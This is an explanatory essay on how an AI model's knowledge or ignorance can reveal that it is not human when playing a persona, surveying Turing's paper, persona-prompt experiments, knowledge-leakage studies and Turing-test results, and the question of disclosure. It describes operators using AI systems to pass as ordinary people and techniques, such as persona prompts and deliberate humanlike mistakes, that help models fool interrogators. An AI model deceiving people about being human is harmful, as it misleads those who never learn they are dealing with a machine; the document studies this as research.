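# What an AI system knows as a sign that it is not human, and what this means for disclosure

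## What a plausible person knows and why a language model differs

An AI system can hold a written conversation as an invented person. Researchers use such systems to stand in for survey respondents, game developers use them to voice characters, and some operators use them to pass for ordinary members of the public. In each role, the system has far more general knowledge than the person it plays, but it may lack small facts that the person would almost certainly know. What a speaker knows or doesn't know can therefore be evidence of whether the speaker is human.

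In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is which. In one of his sample questions, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, though the correct answer is 105721.

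Turing does not mention the error or say whether the witness giving the answer is the person or the machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* assumes it is the machine, and thinks it unlikely that a mathematician of Turing's ability left the mistake in by accident. That is a guess, though the mistake does look well chosen. Someone adding the two numbers on paper gets 12 in the tens column, writes down the 2 and carries the 1 into the hundreds. If they forget that carry but do everything else right, they get 105621.

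Later in the paper Turing takes up an objection: an interrogator could set both witnesses some arithmetic, and the machine's "deadly accuracy" would unmask it. His reply is that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right. It would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of what sort of mistake to make. Being wrong is not enough, in other words; the machine has to be wrong in the way people are wrong, and a dropped carry is a much more human error than a random digit. (Turing saw the mirror image too. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate.)

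Arithmetic was the one obvious thing that Turing's machine would have to hide. A language model has a great deal more.

### One model, many authors

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers give it a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next a little more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes Stephen Wolfram's description of the result, a program that continues a text as one might expect someone to continue it "after seeing what people have written on billions of webpages". Nobody has read that much, since even a person who read eight hours a day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, would get through only about 2.6 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions.

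A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that predicts the next line of a programming manual well has learned some programming, and the same goes for a pharmacology textbook or a forum for people who restore tractors. The model also picks up traces of the kind of person who wrote each text, which is why it can imitate a teenager or a tax lawyer. But the same parameters produce both imitations, and training does not separate what the teenager knows from what the lawyer knows.

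Unlike a language model's knowledge, a single person's knowledge is narrow, as the reading sum suggests, and local. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, argue that passing as a member of a social world ordinarily takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long participation in a community and could not easily write down. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Humans can have the same trouble. In another study they cite, second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

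A person's knowledge also reflects when they acquired it. Someone who left school in 1985 learned a map of Europe with two Germanies, and may have to stop and think about which countries came out of Yugoslavia. The same person knows that it rained this morning without having tried to learn it. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, and anything later has to come from a search tool or from what the operator types in.

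A person's knowledge is also uneven, in ways nobody could predict from a description of the person, because it comes from one particular life. A bus driver may know every result of one football club since 1990 but be unable to name the capital of Australia.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) recounts a thought experiment that Fostel proposed in 1993. An alien robot has absorbed all of Earth's libraries, media and daily conversation, so it lacks the ordinary limits on what a person knows. Fostel thought the robot would fail a Turing test because it would be so unlike any human available for comparison.

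### The persona and its prompt

Operators deal with this by instructing the model to adopt a *persona*, a human identity with traits such as age, education and home. A *persona prompt* is the text, placed before the conversation, that describes the persona and instructs the model to answer as that person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, compared models with and without a persona. In the plainer prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave some background about the game. The persona prompt also described a somewhat introverted 19-year-old with an interest in internet culture and video games. According to one line, the 19-year-old does not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to. The models did considerably better with the persona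 than without it. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the line about knowledge, since the same prompt also changed the style of the replies.

Both prompts also had to supply information that a person would already have. Jones and Bergen included news from the months after the models' training data ended, along with the witness's city and the local time. A student in San Diego knows roughly what time it is there, but the model had no access to the time unless someone put it in the prompt.

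A persona prompt leaves out almost everything about the speaker. It may say that the speaker is 19 and likes video games, but it does not list what such a person has heard of, so the model has to decide that for each question. The line between what a persona could and could not know is the *knowledge boundary*. It is easy to confuse with the limit of the model's own knowledge, which is more familiar because many researchers study whether a model can tell when it doesn't know something and should decline to answer. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-play across cultures, distinguishes the two limits and treats the character's as the one that matters in role-play, so the character should not give an answer beyond that limit even if the model has the right one.

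### Too much and too little

A *knowledge signal* is knowledge or ignorance in an answer that would be improbable for the person the speaker claims to be. It can point in two directions. Suppose a witness says that he left school at 16 and has worked in a warehouse ever since, and then, when asked, writes a correct program in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s that survives mostly in scientific computing. That is too much knowledge. Suppose another says that she lives in Leeds and is sitting at home there, and cannot say whether it is raining. That is too little. (The weather problem belongs to a particular set-up and is not a permanent feature of language models, since a system with a live search tool can look the weather up. Fortran is harder to get rid of, because the only remedy is for the model to withhold something it has.)

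Developers who build characters for games and stories already treat both knowing too much and knowing too little as faults. The grading instructions in *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, label each interview question as one that the character should or should not be able to answer. They count it as a violation to reveal what the character cannot have known or to fail to show what the character ought to know. *MOA* (2025), on training models for role-play, gives the lowest score both for answering a question outside the character's range and for refusing one inside it. A model therefore cannot make a character believable just by feigning ignorance.

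Kabbach draws this as a scale with three zones, where a machine's behaviour is too bad to be normal, good enough to be normal, or too good to be normal. He expects language models to move into the last zone as they improve, because their developers aim for correct answers rather than average ones, and he concludes that such models are unlikely to pass Turing tests consistently. The results with personas count against that forecast, and he allows that developers could aim for normal behaviour instead. His narrower claim, that the normal answer differs from the correct one only for some kinds of behaviour, holds up better. They differ in English spelling, since nearly everyone misspells some words. But the normal answer to how many legs a dog has is also the correct one, so a witness who gives it doesn't reveal whether they are human.

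The gap between what a language model knows and what a plausible person would know depends on who is supposed to be speaking. In an invented online chat, somebody asks, "When's high water today?" and gets the reply, "Ten past four, and it's a big one." If the speaker has said that he keeps a boat in Whitby harbour, the reply is unremarkable. If he has said that he is a student in Birmingham, about as far from the sea as one can get in England, it is peculiar, especially because he answered without hesitation. If the reply were "No idea, sorry," it would be ordinary from the student but odd from the boat owner, so neither answer is humanlike or machinelike by itself.

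What seems plausible for a person to know also depends on the listener. Somebody who grew up inland may not realise that boat owners keep track of the tide, and so would see nothing odd in a boat owner who didn't know it. Judges made the opposite mistake in 1991 at the Loebner Prize contest in Boston, an early public version of the Turing test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), written by one of the contest's referees, describes ten judges conversing with six programs and two people, each on a set topic. One of the people, Cynthia Clay, had chosen Shakespeare. Judges classed her as a computer three times, and at least one did so because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare, which underestimated how much an enthusiast can know. None of the six programs discussed Shakespeare, and much of what they typed was the judge's own words with the pronouns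 changed.

Clay's case also shows that a knowledge signal can establish only that an answer fits badly with a claimed identity, or with somebody's idea of that identity. A machine is one explanation, but the warehouse worker in the Fortran example may be a human who taught himself in the evenings, lied about leaving school, or pasted in something from a chatbot.

### Three questions to keep apart

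People who discuss AI systems that pose as humans often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether a model can withhold knowledge, whether anyone notices when it doesn't, and whether anyone is entitled to be told they are dealing with an AI system.

An experimenter can measure whether a model can hold back what it knows from its behaviour, without a human judge. Recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that characters played by openly downloadable models regularly used information from speech they could not have heard, although most of the models could state correctly what the character had perceived. Recognising what a character knows and acting only on that knowledge are evidently separate abilities. Most of the proprietary models in the study rarely made this mistake, at least with the scenes in their usual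 format. A model can also reveal knowledge indirectly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, explicitly told personas that they had never heard of some real product, substance or organisation. The personas denied knowing it, but still rated the real ones with a good record above invented names of the same type.

An interrogator would hardly catch that last effect, which appears only in averages over many paired ratings, so whether people notice such signs needs separate evidence. In its account of the Turing test, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) separates how much information a response carries about its source from whether a human or artificial interrogator can extract it. Human interrogators found that information harder to extract from GPT-5 than from GPT-4. When an interrogator fails to spot a machine, the machine may have left no trace, or it may have left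 one that nobody knew how to read, and a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish the two. A model can also get better at feigning ignorance while interrogators independently get better at questioning it.

Whether people are owed a notice that they are talking to an AI is a question of ethics and law, and how often a persona passes as human can't settle it. Jones and Bergen suggest that some of the worst harms from language models might occur where people don't know they are talking to one. By that reasoning, the case for a notice is strongest when the persona is flawless, because the other person can't find out alone. But a clumsy persona does not obviously remove the need for a notice. An expert would have noticed the persona's knowledge of Fortran, but that doesn't help someone who never thought to ask about it. Lawmakers can still make the requirement depend on how easily people can tell,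 as the European Union has done. Its rules require no notice where it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they are dealing with AI.

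## How a model's own knowledge gets into a persona's answers

A persona prompt changes what a language model writes but does not remove any of its knowledge. A model playing someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still has whatever it learned about psyllium husk in training. *Knowledge leakage* occurs when a persona's answers include facts that the model has but the persona could not have. The model may have learned these facts in training, or they may be in its input, for instance because a game engine sends it the whole scene, including a conversation that the character could not hear. Developers can do much more about facts in the input, since they decide what goes into it. They have no simple way to remove a fact from a trained model.

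### A crowd that knows the melting point of aluminium

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had language models play the subjects in classic experiments. One experiment tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the median of many people's guesses tends to be close to the truth even when the guesses vary widely. In the prompt, they named a participant, such as Ms. Huang, explained that she could not look anything up and should make her best guess, and left a blank for a whole number. They simulated a crowd by repeating the prompt with different names.

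When real people estimated the melting temperature of aluminium in degrees Celsius, their median answer was 240, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. The right answer is 660. When several of the larger models simulated people answering the same question, the middle half of the answers were all exactly 660. One model did this on all ten questions, including how many chromosomes a dog has (78). Aher and colleagues called the effect *hyper-accuracy distortion*.

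No single answer here is a sign that the speaker is not human. The persona was only a title and a surname, and some people called Ms. Huang presumably work in foundries and might know the answer. The answers taken together are a sign, because there is no crowd in which most people know the melting point of aluminium to the degree.

An older model, which its developer had not tuned to be helpful and truthful, guessed more like people do. Its median guess for aluminium was 435 degrees, with a spread of 887 degrees. Aher and colleagues suspected that the tuning caused the distortion. The pattern across successive models fits this explanation, but they could not confirm it because OpenAI had not published how those models differed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that models without such tuning reproduce many typical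 human errors, though usually less often than people make them.

Newer models still outperform the people they are told to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils who had taken reading comprehension tests. They told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". The real pupils got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer of the two Gemini models tested, got 98.5%. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

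The text given to the model in that test contained the answers, so the persona's answers reflected the model's reading skill rather than stored facts. To fail like a ten-year-old, the model has to choose the questions that a ten-year-old would get wrong, and telling it in general terms that pupils make mistakes doesn't help much with that. Balog and Bakken came closer to the real scores by having the model answer from a short list of statements extracted from the text, which limits the information it can use.

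Conversation seems to make leakage worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated primary-school pupils that teachers practise on. Each pupil had a profile listing what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. When pupils departed from their profiles, it was mostly by being too competent. The researchers then retested moments where GPT-5.3-chat had slipped. In the subtraction lesson, it slipped again in 61.7% of cases when they asked the teacher's question on its own, and in 88.3% when they replayed the conversation first. They had picked cases that went wrong in conversation, which favours this result, but most of the other models showed the same pattern. More capable models generally leaked less. Making GPT-5.5 reason at length before each reply did not reduce leakage in conversation and, if anything, slightly increased it.

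### Characters who know their own future

Some personas are set at a particular point in time. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models playing characters from four series of novels, each at a specific moment in the story. In its opening example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which happens years later. Although instructed not to mention the future, GPT-4o kept to what the character could know only 46% of the time on questions about later events. It scored 90% on past events that the character had witnessed, so its knowledge of the books was adequate.

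Ahn and colleagues then added a step in which the same model first checked whether the question concerned the future. If it did, they inserted a note that the character should not answer. The score on later events rose to 94.5%, but the score on events the character had witnessed fell to 83%. GPT-4o could evidently withhold a fact when the prompt marked that particular question as out of bounds.

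Researchers who test forecasting run into the same problem when they ask a model to pretend it is, say, 2018 so they can check its predictions against what happened. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question didn't mention it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly for the later fact, but only about 19.2% of the time when it asked about something the later fact had caused. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions, though they still failed often.

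Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, got a model to respect its assigned cutoff date more often by having it first restate the date in a sentence and then recall some relevant facts with their years. They tested Llama 3.3 on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. When the cutoff was at or before the event, the model should have denied that the event had ever occurred. It did so 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two extra steps. The remaining failures can't come from ignorance, since the model knew all the events. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate on questions of the Olympics type, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later facts.

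A persona that mentions its own wedding too early has made a mistake that anyone can read. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for leakage that leaves no trace in the text. Nine models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments, under an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score,

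$$B = (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets of events. Even with the instruction, they did better on the events that were already in their training data. It removed only 48% of the advantage they had without it. The remaining advantage was larger in models trained to reason, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning passed a check for references to later events.

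The later events may have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past those events, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

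### Rating things the persona has never heard of

A survey rating has no correct answer to check it against, unlike a forecast, which eventually turns out right or wrong. If a persona rates a company 4 out of 7, nobody can tell from the rating alone whether the model's knowledge of the company affected it. Lee and colleagues addressed this problem by pairing every real item with a similar invented one.

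The real items were obscure but checkable names from six fields, such as food additives and civic organisations. Each was paired with a made-up name of similar form and apparent type. For example, the twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". The researchers generated 1,158 candidate twins and threw out 697 because at least one of the models under test claimed to recognise them. The final set had 178 pairs, 88 in which the real item had a favourable public record and 90 in which it had an unfavourable one. The same persona rated both names in a pair. Its rating habits and any associations from the name's form should affect both ratings alike, so a difference between them suggests that the model knows something about the real item.

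The study collected 145,560 ratings from five endpoints (models as their developers serve them to paying customers) in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 families. In the main condition, the prompt included a sentence stating that the persona had never heard of the item. A separate check at two of the endpoints asked personas with that sentence whether they knew each of 24 real items. No persona claimed to in any of the 96 questions at each endpoint. Anyone judging by these answers would have concluded that the instruction worked.

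In the ratings, by contrast, real items with a favourable record scored higher than their twins, by an average of 0.324 points on the 7-point scale (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The average difference was positive at all five endpoints, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored above their own twins. Real items with an unfavourable record scored an average of 0.077 points higher than their twins, which is too close to zero to count as a difference.

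It would be natural to conclude that good reputations leak and bad ones don't. But a near-zero average can also come from two effects that cancel. Suppose that the model's knowledge moves a rating in two ways. A real name may seem familiar, which shifts the rating by some amount $f$ whatever the item's record. The record itself shifts it by an amount $s$, upwards if it is good and downwards if it is bad. Then

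$$d_{\text{pos}} = f + s, \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = f - s.$$

Half the sum of the two differences gives the familiarity effect and half the difference between them gives the effect of the record. Lee and colleagues call these $F$ and $S$:

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}.$$

For household chemicals, $d_{\text{pos}}$ was +0.285 and $d_{\text{neg}}$ was −0.565, so $F = (d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}})/2 = -0.140$ and $S = (d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}})/2 = +0.425$. The record accounted for most of the effect. Personas rated real chemicals with a documented hazard as less safe than invented ones, although according to the prompt the personas had never heard of them.

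For brands the result is the other way round:

| Field | $d_{\text{pos}}$ | $d_{\text{neg}}$ | $F$ (familiarity) | $S$ (record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
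| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

Personas were more willing to buy from a real company with a bad record than from a company that does not exist, probably because of the question they were asked. For brands, Lee and colleagues asked how likely the person was to buy, whereas for household chemicals they asked how safe the product was, which is what the record is about. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and because each field had its own question, they can't separate the effect of the question from that of the field.

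The algebra also assumes that good and bad records have equal and opposite effects. The negative $F$ for household chemicals casts doubt on this, since there is no obvious reason for a familiar name to make a product seem less safe. It is more likely that a known hazard lowers a rating by more than a clean record raises it. That would change the values of $F$ and $S$, but $d_{\text{neg}}$ would still be clearly negative for household chemicals and clearly positive for brands.

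A more serious gap is that the study includes no people who had never heard of the items. Someone who meets "psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb" for the first time might also prefer the one that contains an English word. The names evidently carry some hints of their own, because without any persona the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones. So the 0.324 shows how far the answers departed from what the prompt specified, but nobody knows how far they were from what real people would answer. It is also small compared with the gap for expert personas, which were free to use what the model knew and rated items with good records at least 2.8 points above items with bad ones.

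### Speech the character could not follow

The experiments in Zhang's study concern facts in the model's input. In a typical scene, a game character who knows no Spanish stands near two mechanics, who remark in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence, which the model can translate, and a list of the languages the character speaks. The character should reply that he didn't understand, but with many models he says that the mechanics were talking about a mirror.

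He might have guessed, so Zhang also gave each scene a twin that differs only in the object and the place. A reply uses the *target* if it names the object or place from its own version, and the *foil* if it names one from the other version. Net use is the share of replies that use the target minus the share that use the foil. If 75 of 100 replies name their own version's fact and 5 name the other's, net use is 70 percentage points. Guessing would produce the target and the foil equally often, so net use would be zero.

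Across 11 models that anyone can download, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know, and 72.2 points for English speech that the input marked as inaudible to the character. Net use stayed above 50 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said. In a second experiment, characters also revealed actions they couldn't see and private messages they couldn't read. The hidden facts influenced what characters did as well, and when four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact moved the choice by 49 to 63 points.

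Five of the six proprietary models leaked much less. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in all four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 9. When the character could follow the speech, these five repeated it in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply avoiding the subject. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points when the input only listed the character's languages, but at 3 with a higher reasoning setting. Size alone does not explain the low scores, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large downloadable model, leaked at 71 and 78 points.

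Good behaviour in one format did not guarantee it in another, so a developer who tests a character in one format learns rather little about how it will behave in the next. Gemma-4-31B, one of the downloadable models, used unheard speech at 51 points in the first experiment and at no more than 4 in the second, although the boundary was the same. Zhang traced the difference by moving features of one prompt into the other, one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, a different description of the character raised it from 9 to 68. When all the features changed together, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but barely changed for the other four proprietary models.

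The remedy that worked was to stop sending the model what the character could not perceive. Zhang replaced each such event with its observable part, for example that Alex "appears to put something away". This lowered average net use in the downloadable models from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Asking the model to do the filtering itself worked less well, because it also removed things the character had heard or read.

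*Staying In Character* (2026) applies a similar idea to characters from novels, whose memory contains only what they had access to by a given point in the book. This controls what the system retrieves, but if the novel is famous, the model probably learned the plot in training anyway. The remedy also needs a system that tracks who perceives what, which a game engine does routinely.

The game scenes were short and built from templates, each with one hidden fact, and most of the results for proprietary models come from a single run with one type of question. An AI system that poses as a member of the public has the operator's instructions and perhaps web search results in its input, but seldom somebody else's secret conversation. Nobody has shown that the figures from the game scenes also apply to instructions or search results.

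### Stating a boundary and crossing it

Most of the models that leaked in Zhang's scenes could answer correctly when asked, out of character and in a separate call, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For speech in a foreign language, ten of the 11 downloadable models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but they leaked just as much in the scenes they got right. Sometimes a character denies understanding the speech and reveals its content in the same reply, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

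*CHARM* measured this gap for stored knowledge. It first asked a character whether he had heard of some later invention or some person from outside his world, and then put a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option of declining. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowledge 86.9% of the time, but declined the factual question only 45.2% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures were 94.0% and 64.4%. Where a model denied knowing a person and then picked the right answer, the researchers checked whether it really had the fact, by asking about it again with the model playing that person. GPT-5.5 had it in 510 of 519 cases, so luck explains hardly any of them. (A multiple-choice question does invite an answer, and the rates might be lower in free conversation.)

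This looks less strange given what each question requires. A model can answer "Could this character have heard of the telephone?" well by using everything it knows. "How does a telephone work?" calls for an explanation, and the same knowledge now leads to the wrong reply. To reply in character, the model has to recognize that the character couldn't know the answer and let that outweigh the correct explanation it has readily available. Nothing in the way a language model works forces it to make this check before answering. That fits the results of Ahn and colleagues, who found that a separate check for future events helped a great deal.

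Training may also lead models to put their own knowledge into a persona's answers. Aher and colleagues suspected that their crowds were over-informed because developers reward models for correct and helpful answers. Zhang suggests that fiction is another cause, since authors often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that a character has missed. A model that has learned from novels may continue a scene as the author would, with knowledge of the whole scene. In support of this, models that wrote the character's line explicitly as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models that spoke as the character, at 76 and 81 points against 82 and 87. The similarity is suggestive, but the study did not look inside the models, and the result is also consistent with other explanations.

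*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a model's inability to "unknow" what it has learned, so that expert knowledge shapes even its imitation of a beginner. It proposes writing down what a simulated student can use, including misconceptions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* suggests having a second model estimate the probability that someone with the persona's background would know a given fact, and letting the answer through with that probability. This would suit hyper-accuracy well, because the goal there is a crowd in which the right number of people know the answer. The idea was still exploratory, and it depends on the second model accurately estimating what people know.

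### The human curse of knowledge

People also find it hard to set aside what they know, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, participants read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers, putting a red one where the blue one was. Some participants were told that the violin was now in the red container, and others only that it was in a different one. All of them estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Vicki doesn't know the violin has been moved, so its real location should not affect the estimates. But participants who knew it was in the red container put the chance that she would look there first at 34% on average, compared with 23% for the others.

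*Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* summarises one explanation, that people start from their own view and adjust it towards the other person's, but stop too early. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran the experiment seven more times with larger samples and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. In their largest version, the averages were about 22% and 17%.

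Zhang borrows the name for the study's title, but the leaks in the game scenes are much larger than the human effect. Participants who knew where the violin was still assigned most of the probability to the blue container, and their knowledge shifted the estimate only slightly. Nobody has tested human actors on the same game scenes, but it is hard to imagine two thirds of them translating a language their character does not speak. The small shift in ratings that Lee and colleagues measured is closer to the human effect.

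Even there, the comparison is limited. The curse affects someone who knows a thing and tries to think like someone who doesn't, so it is evidence of how well a human actor might play an ignorant character. But the person a persona describes is not acting. A real warehouse worker who has never heard of psyllium husk has no knowledge of it to set aside, so a model that revealed only as much as a good actor would still differ from him slightly.

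### What still leaks from a strong model

The two studies from October 2026 report different results for commercial models. All five of those tested by Lee and colleagues leaked, while five of Zhang's six hardly did. The studies tested different sets of models, but they differ mainly in what they count. In the game scenes, a reply leaks only if it names the hidden object or place, so a shift of a third of a point on a rating scale would not count. In the ratings study, no persona with the explicit sentence claimed to know a real item. Both sets of results fit a model that rarely states a forbidden fact outright but is still slightly influenced by it.

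How rarely models cross the boundary of a persona's knowledge depends on how clearly the prompt marks it. In the ratings study, the prompt named the item that the persona had never heard of, and in the game scenes it recorded what the character could hear and understand. Recent models still often cross the boundary when they have to work it out themselves. GPT-5.5 did so in more than half of the factual questions in *CHARM*, and the simulated Norwegian pupils got nearly everything right. Even in the ratings study, personas given only a general description of someone with little knowledge, without a sentence about the item, claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items. This is a problem for personas in open conversation, because an operator can't list in advance everything that a stranger might ask about.

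The small shifts that remain under an explicit instruction are no use for exposing a single speaker. When Lee and colleagues compared individual ratings, the real item scored higher than its twin only 17.6 percentage points more often than it scored lower, with ties counted as neither. But if survey researchers replace a thousand respondents with personas played by one model, the same shift can affect all of them, and adding another thousand personas will not average it out.

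## What human judges make of a speaker's knowledge

An interrogator in a Turing test has only a few minutes with one or two strangers, so a witness's knowledge can reveal that it is an AI only if some sign of it appears in a handful of messages and the interrogator recognises that sign as odd.

### One witness or two

Turing's own game is a three-party test, with an interrogator, one human witness and one machine. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human.

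Two-party and three-party tests can give different impressions of the same machine. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) mentions a two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The interrogators could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, although the 54% alone looks like guessing, and they were also inclined to answer "human". That inclination makes no difference in a three-party test, because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human. The machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and at 50% the interrogators do no better than chance.

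A second witness also helps an interrogator who wants to test knowledge. If one witness explains what the Peace of Westphalia settled and the other asks what it was, the interrogator knows that one of the replies came from a person and only has to decide which.

Jones and Bergen used the three-party design for their 2025 experiments with the introverted 19-year-old persona. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results, from 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. Some games used ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. ELIZA is a 1960s program that follows simple rules and mostly turns the other person's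 words back into questions.

| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four. Without it, the same model lost almost two thirds of its games. (The persona had done best of five that Jones and Bergen tried out beforehand, so 73% is a poor guide to what an arbitrary persona would achieve.)

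GPT-4o and ELIZA, in the bottom two rows, did about equally badly, although GPT-4o could have answered almost anything an interrogator thought to ask and ELIZA could answer nothing. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was unlike the AI systems they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Interrogators evidently compare a witness with their idea of a machine as well as their idea of a person, and by 2025 most people thought of a machine as polite and well informed.

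Because the five-minute games typically contained only about eight messages, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with new players from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators still could not tell the human from either language model, even with nearly three times as many messages.

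### What interrogators ask and what gives a witness away

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask about sums, chess and poetry. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. (One game could count towards several of these.)

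Small talk seldom tests the limits of what a speaker knows. A 19-year-old could give any answer to a question about someone's weekend, so a model can reply without hiding any knowledge. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at telling models from humans. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love. Questions about the weather should be harder for a model, but an interrogator who doesn't know where the witness lives can't check the answer, and "cloudy, kinda gross" is plausible in most places.

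The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts follow the same pattern. They cited the witness's language most often (27%), then the flow of the conversation (23%), and quite a few wrote only that they had a feeling. They seldom mentioned knowledge, but when they judged a witness human because it lacked some knowledge, they tended to be right, and these verdicts were among the most accurate. One interrogator explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another preferred a witness who had made an error.

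Jones and Bergen conclude that a modern language model "must appear to feign ignorance on topics most people are not knowledgeable about". Turing had expected that his machine would have to do this only for arithmetic.

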